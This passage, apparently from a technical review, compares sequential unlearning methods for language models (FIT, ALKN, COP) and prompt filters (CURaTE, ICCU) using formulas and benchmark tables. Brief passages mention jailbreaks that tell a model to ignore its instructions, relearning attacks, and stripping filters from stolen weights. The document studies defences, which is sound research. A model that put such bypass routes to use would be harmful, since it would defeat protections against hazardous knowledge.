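In the second step, FIT chooses an unlearning method based on the request's importance, measured as the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to the request's input embedding. When this gradient is large, small changes to the input would strongly affect the loss. For these requests, FIT uses a gentle method, negative preference optimization with a term that holds the model's other predictions steady. For requests of medium importance, it uses negative preference optimization alone. For the least important, it trains the model on random labels, which is harsher but does little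 harm in these cases.

The third step limits which layers can change. FIT switches off one layer at a time, measures how much the loss on the request changes, and updates only the 25% of layers with the largest effect. In a 32-layer model, that is eight layers, which can differ between requests.

Xu and colleagues tested FIT on five models with 6 to 14 billion weights, in sequences of up to 300 requests. Earlier studies had typically used fewer than ten. They scored forgetting as

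max(0, 1 − |*F*/*F*\* − 1|)

where *F* measures how well the model reproduces the removed texts and *F*\* is the same measure for a model that never trained on them. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and removing too much lowers the score just as removing too little does. They scored retention in the same way on the texts to keep. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B.

| Method | Forgetting, 60 requests | Retention, 60 requests | Forgetting, 300 requests | Retention, 300 requests | MMLU, 300 requests | School mathematics, 300 requests |
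| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model never trained on the removed texts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66.0% | 58.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24.4% | 0.0% |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 58.4% | 50.8% |
| ALKN | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 62.2% | 57.1% |
| FIT | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 65.6% | 57.0% |

After 300 requests, FIT had lowered the model's MMLU score by less than half a point. It did more damage to texts similar to the target, where retention fell to 0.71 within the first 120 requests and then stayed about level. FIT preserved mathematics less well in Qwen3-14B, which scored 74.3%, compared with 84.8% for the reference model.

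Xu and colleagues removed each step in turn to see which mattered most. Without the choice of method, Llama's forgetting score after 300 requests fell from 0.73 to 0.14, and its mathematics score fell to 14.1%. Without the choice of layers, the forgetting score fell to 0.40, and without the filter it fell only to 0.66. Since the filter deals with overlap between requests, overlap seems to have been the smallest of the three problems, at least on this test.

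The filter might also drop a request that is still needed. It compares each request with the list of earlier ones, and the second check measures only how much a chunk affects the loss. If a later removal restored the fact about the Velm clock and the developer asked to remove it again, FIT might drop the request as a repeat.

Xu and colleagues found that FIT held up comparatively well when they fine-tuned the edited models on other data or compressed them to four bits per weight. But they assumed that an attacker would not have the forget set. That assumption is reasonable for private records, which are hard to obtain, but less so for hazardous knowledge, much of which is in published papers.

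### ALKN and orthogonal projection

Wuerkaixi and colleagues' method, ALKN, is based on task vectors. For each request, it fine-tunes a copy of the model to know the forget set better, then subtracts the change:

*θ*ₜ = *θ*ₜ₋₁ − *λ*(*θ*ₜ* − *θ*ₜ₋₁)

where *θ*ₜ* is the fine-tuned copy and *λ* sets the strength of the removal. If earlier removals have already weakened a fact, the copy has a lot to relearn, so the change is large and subtracting it does too much damage. ALKN therefore multiplies each token's loss by

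*y* = 1 / (1 + exp(*s*(1 − *p*)))

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token before this removal, and *s* is a constant. With *s* = 5, a token that the model still predicts with probability 0.95 gets a weight of 0.44, while one that has already fallen to 0.1 gets 0.01. The fine-tuning thus largely ignores what the model has half forgotten.

ALKN also tries to change different weights for each removal request. A mask, updated during training, selects weights that matter to the removal and that should be possible to change without harming performance on retained text. It avoids weights that earlier removals used, and if training has to change one of those anyway, it uses a lower learning rate. In the test with five groups of authors, ALKN's utility score fell only from 0.524 to 0.453.

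Belieni and colleagues argue that using different weights isn't enough, because every input passes through the whole network. Their method, continual orthogonal projection (COP), instead protects the model's response to texts it has already forgotten. A layer multiplies an incoming activation vector *x* by a matrix *W*, so a change Δ*W* alters the result by Δ*W x*. COP stores the main directions of the activations from earlier forget sets as the columns of a matrix *V*. It then replaces each new gradient *G* with

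*G̃* = *G*(*I* − *VV*ᵀ)

where *I* is the identity matrix. This removes the part of the gradient that would change the response to those directions. If the only stored direction is (1, 0) and a row of the gradient is (3, 4), the projected row is (0, 4). Multiplying it by (1, 0) gives zero, so the layer still responds to the old text as before.

Belieni and colleagues prove that the model's output for an earlier example will never change if the stored directions cover all the activations for that example and every update avoids those directions. In practice, COP keeps at most 256 directions per layer for each request and doesn't project the updates to some weights, so the protection is approximate. It also doesn't cover paraphrases of a removed text. COP preserves only what the earlier removal achieved, so a fact that was merely suppressed stays in the weights.

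Each removal with COP also leaves less room for later ones. Many layers in Llama 3.2 1B take 2,048 inputs, so they could no longer change after eight requests if each request used its full allowance. A lower allowance would leave more room but protect less.

The next table shows Llama 3.2 1B after five requests, each removing two invented authors. Overlap measures how closely the model's answers about these authors match the correct ones, so lower is better. The original model had a utility of 0.599 and an overlap of 0.83.

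| Method | Utility alone | Utility with COP | Overlap alone | Overlap with COP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent | 0.159 | 0.461 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.496 | 0.532 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| SimNPO | 0.463 | 0.517 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Training on "I don't know" | 0.037 | 0.465 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

COP prevented two methods from collapsing and slightly improved the other two. Gradient ascent has a lower overlap without COP because the model had almost stopped working. In a further test on real people whom a larger model had learned about in pretraining, COP raised SimNPO's final utility from 0.620 to 0.720 but made almost no difference to negative preference optimization. Belieni and colleagues ran each experiment only once, with five requests and models of up to 3 billion weights, and didn't test relearning.

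In the same comparison on invented authors, ALKN's utility fell to 0.004, but it lost little in its own paper's test and held up reasonably well over 300 requests in FIT's test. The three tests used different models, data and settings, and each paper's new method performed best in its own test, so it is too early to rank the methods.

A method can also preserve usefulness by removing less. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) added a term to SimNPO that separates the model's internal activity on forget texts from its activity on other texts. Between the first and last of four news removals, the model lost 37.1% of its retained knowledge with SimNPO alone and 3.0% with the added term. But forgetting weakened over the sequence, and the final overall scores were close, at 0.489 with the term and 0.460 without it.

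### Tests on authors and rumours

None of these experiments on FIT, ALKN or COP removed hazardous knowledge. ALKN's tests used news, Harry Potter and invented authors, while COP's used famous people and invented authors. FIT's main test has a "harmful" category, but GPT-4o wrote all 600 texts in the test, and the harmful ones contain material such as rumours. Wu and colleagues used arithmetic and general questions.

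Removal requests about different authors share a format but few facts. Successive removals in weapons biology would probably overlap much more, both with one another and with ordinary virology. Earlier removals might then have already partly removed the target of a new request, as in cascading degradation, or COP might have already blocked many of the directions needed to remove it. Most of the tests also removed facts that the models had just learned in fine-tuning, which may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining.

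### Filters that leave the weights alone

The simplest way to avoid accumulated damage is not to edit the model. In *CURaTE* (2026), Bae, Lee and Yang treat each removal as a new entry in a list of forbidden topics. A separate, much smaller model turns every forget request into an embedding and stores it. When a user sends a prompt, the system compares its embedding with all the stored ones and refuses if

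highest similarity ≥ *δ*

where *δ* is a threshold. Otherwise the language model answers as usual.

This depends on an embedding model that can tell a reworded question from a different one that looks similar. "How far out is Velm's harbour clock?" should match "How fast is the harbour clock in Velm?", but "How tall is the harbour clock in Velm?" should not. Bae and colleagues trained theirs on 18,000 question pairs, including both kinds, before any forget requests arrived. Across four benchmarks, it caught 93% of the questions it should have blocked, and 90% of the questions it blocked were correctly blocked. The 90% fell to 58% when the training pairs included no deceptively similar questions.

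Bae and colleagues tested the filter on up to ten rounds of removal requests, using private facts about real people, invented authors, common misconceptions and school science. Adding a batch of requests took 0.04 seconds, compared with about 3 to 5.5 minutes for methods that trained on the requests. The filter added 0.01 seconds to each prompt. Knowledge unrelated to the requests was almost unaffected, but on harmless questions that resembled the misconceptions, the score for correct answers fell from 0.70 to 0.59 by the last round.

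ICCU (Pan and Wang, 2026) adds a second check. It sorts the texts in each removal request into groups, has a language model write a short refusal rule for each group, and then discards the texts. If a prompt's embedding is close enough to the stored groups, a language model checks whether any of the nearest rules applies.

ICCU is the only method here with results on hazardous knowledge. Pan and Wang tested it on WMDP, adding biology, cybersecurity and chemistry in turn. With two models, ICCU refused 93% to 97% of the questions in each field and about 3% of MMLU questions. For Llama 3 8B, refusals on MMLU rose to 5.0% when ICCU used only the embeddings and to 27.4% when it used only the rules. In a separate test on invented authors, jailbreaks that told the model to play a role or ignore its instructions made little difference.

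These figures are probably too favourable. The three requests contained 1,273, 1,987 and 408 items, exactly the numbers of questions in WMDP, so the filter seems to have been built from the same questions used to test it. New questions on the same subjects could be harder to catch. There could also be damage to adjacent knowledge that the MMLU figure doesn't show, since ICCU could refuse every virology question in that test and still refuse only 3% overall.

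As with data filters, wrong refusals would far outnumber right ones, because hazardous prompts are rare. If one prompt in a thousand were hazardous, ICCU would refuse about 31 harmless prompts for every hazardous one it stopped. The real ratio might be lower, because few everyday prompts are as close to the forbidden topics as some MMLU questions.

Pan and Wang also applied weight-editing methods to the same sequence of hazardous topics. RMU lowered Llama 3 8B's MMLU score from 60.6% to 26.4%, while the version of ICCU that filters prompts before answering kept it at 60.6%. The comparison doesn't show how much of RMU's damage came from repeated edits, since Diamant and colleagues found that a single RMU edit could do nearly as much harm to a Llama model.

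Filters can accumulate a different kind of damage, wrongly refusing more harmless prompts as they grow. Each new entry can only make CURaTE refuse more. If each entry independently blocked 0.1% of harmless prompts, 300 entries would block about 26%. The measured growth is much smaller. ICCU with Llama refused 1.9% of MMLU questions with only the biology rules and 3.1% with all three sets, and its refusals of earlier topics hardly changed across twenty removal requests about invented authors. A developer can also undo a mistake by deleting an entry, which is much easier than repairing weights.

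An update to the language model doesn't change CURaTE's filter either, so training the model on new data can't change what the filter blocks. ICCU is less independent because a language model applies its rules, and updating that model could change how it applies them.

Both filters check the prompt, so they can miss knowledge that a user reaches indirectly. For example, a question about what Velm's clock shows when the noon ferry leaves may not resemble anything in the forget request. Bae and colleagues haven't fully tested CURaTE against jailbreaks.

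Ren and colleagues classify input-based methods as suppression, and Pan and Wang acknowledge that the knowledge stays in the weights. Someone who downloads or steals the weights can therefore run the model without the filter, and doesn't need to retrain it or search for hidden facts to recover the knowledge.
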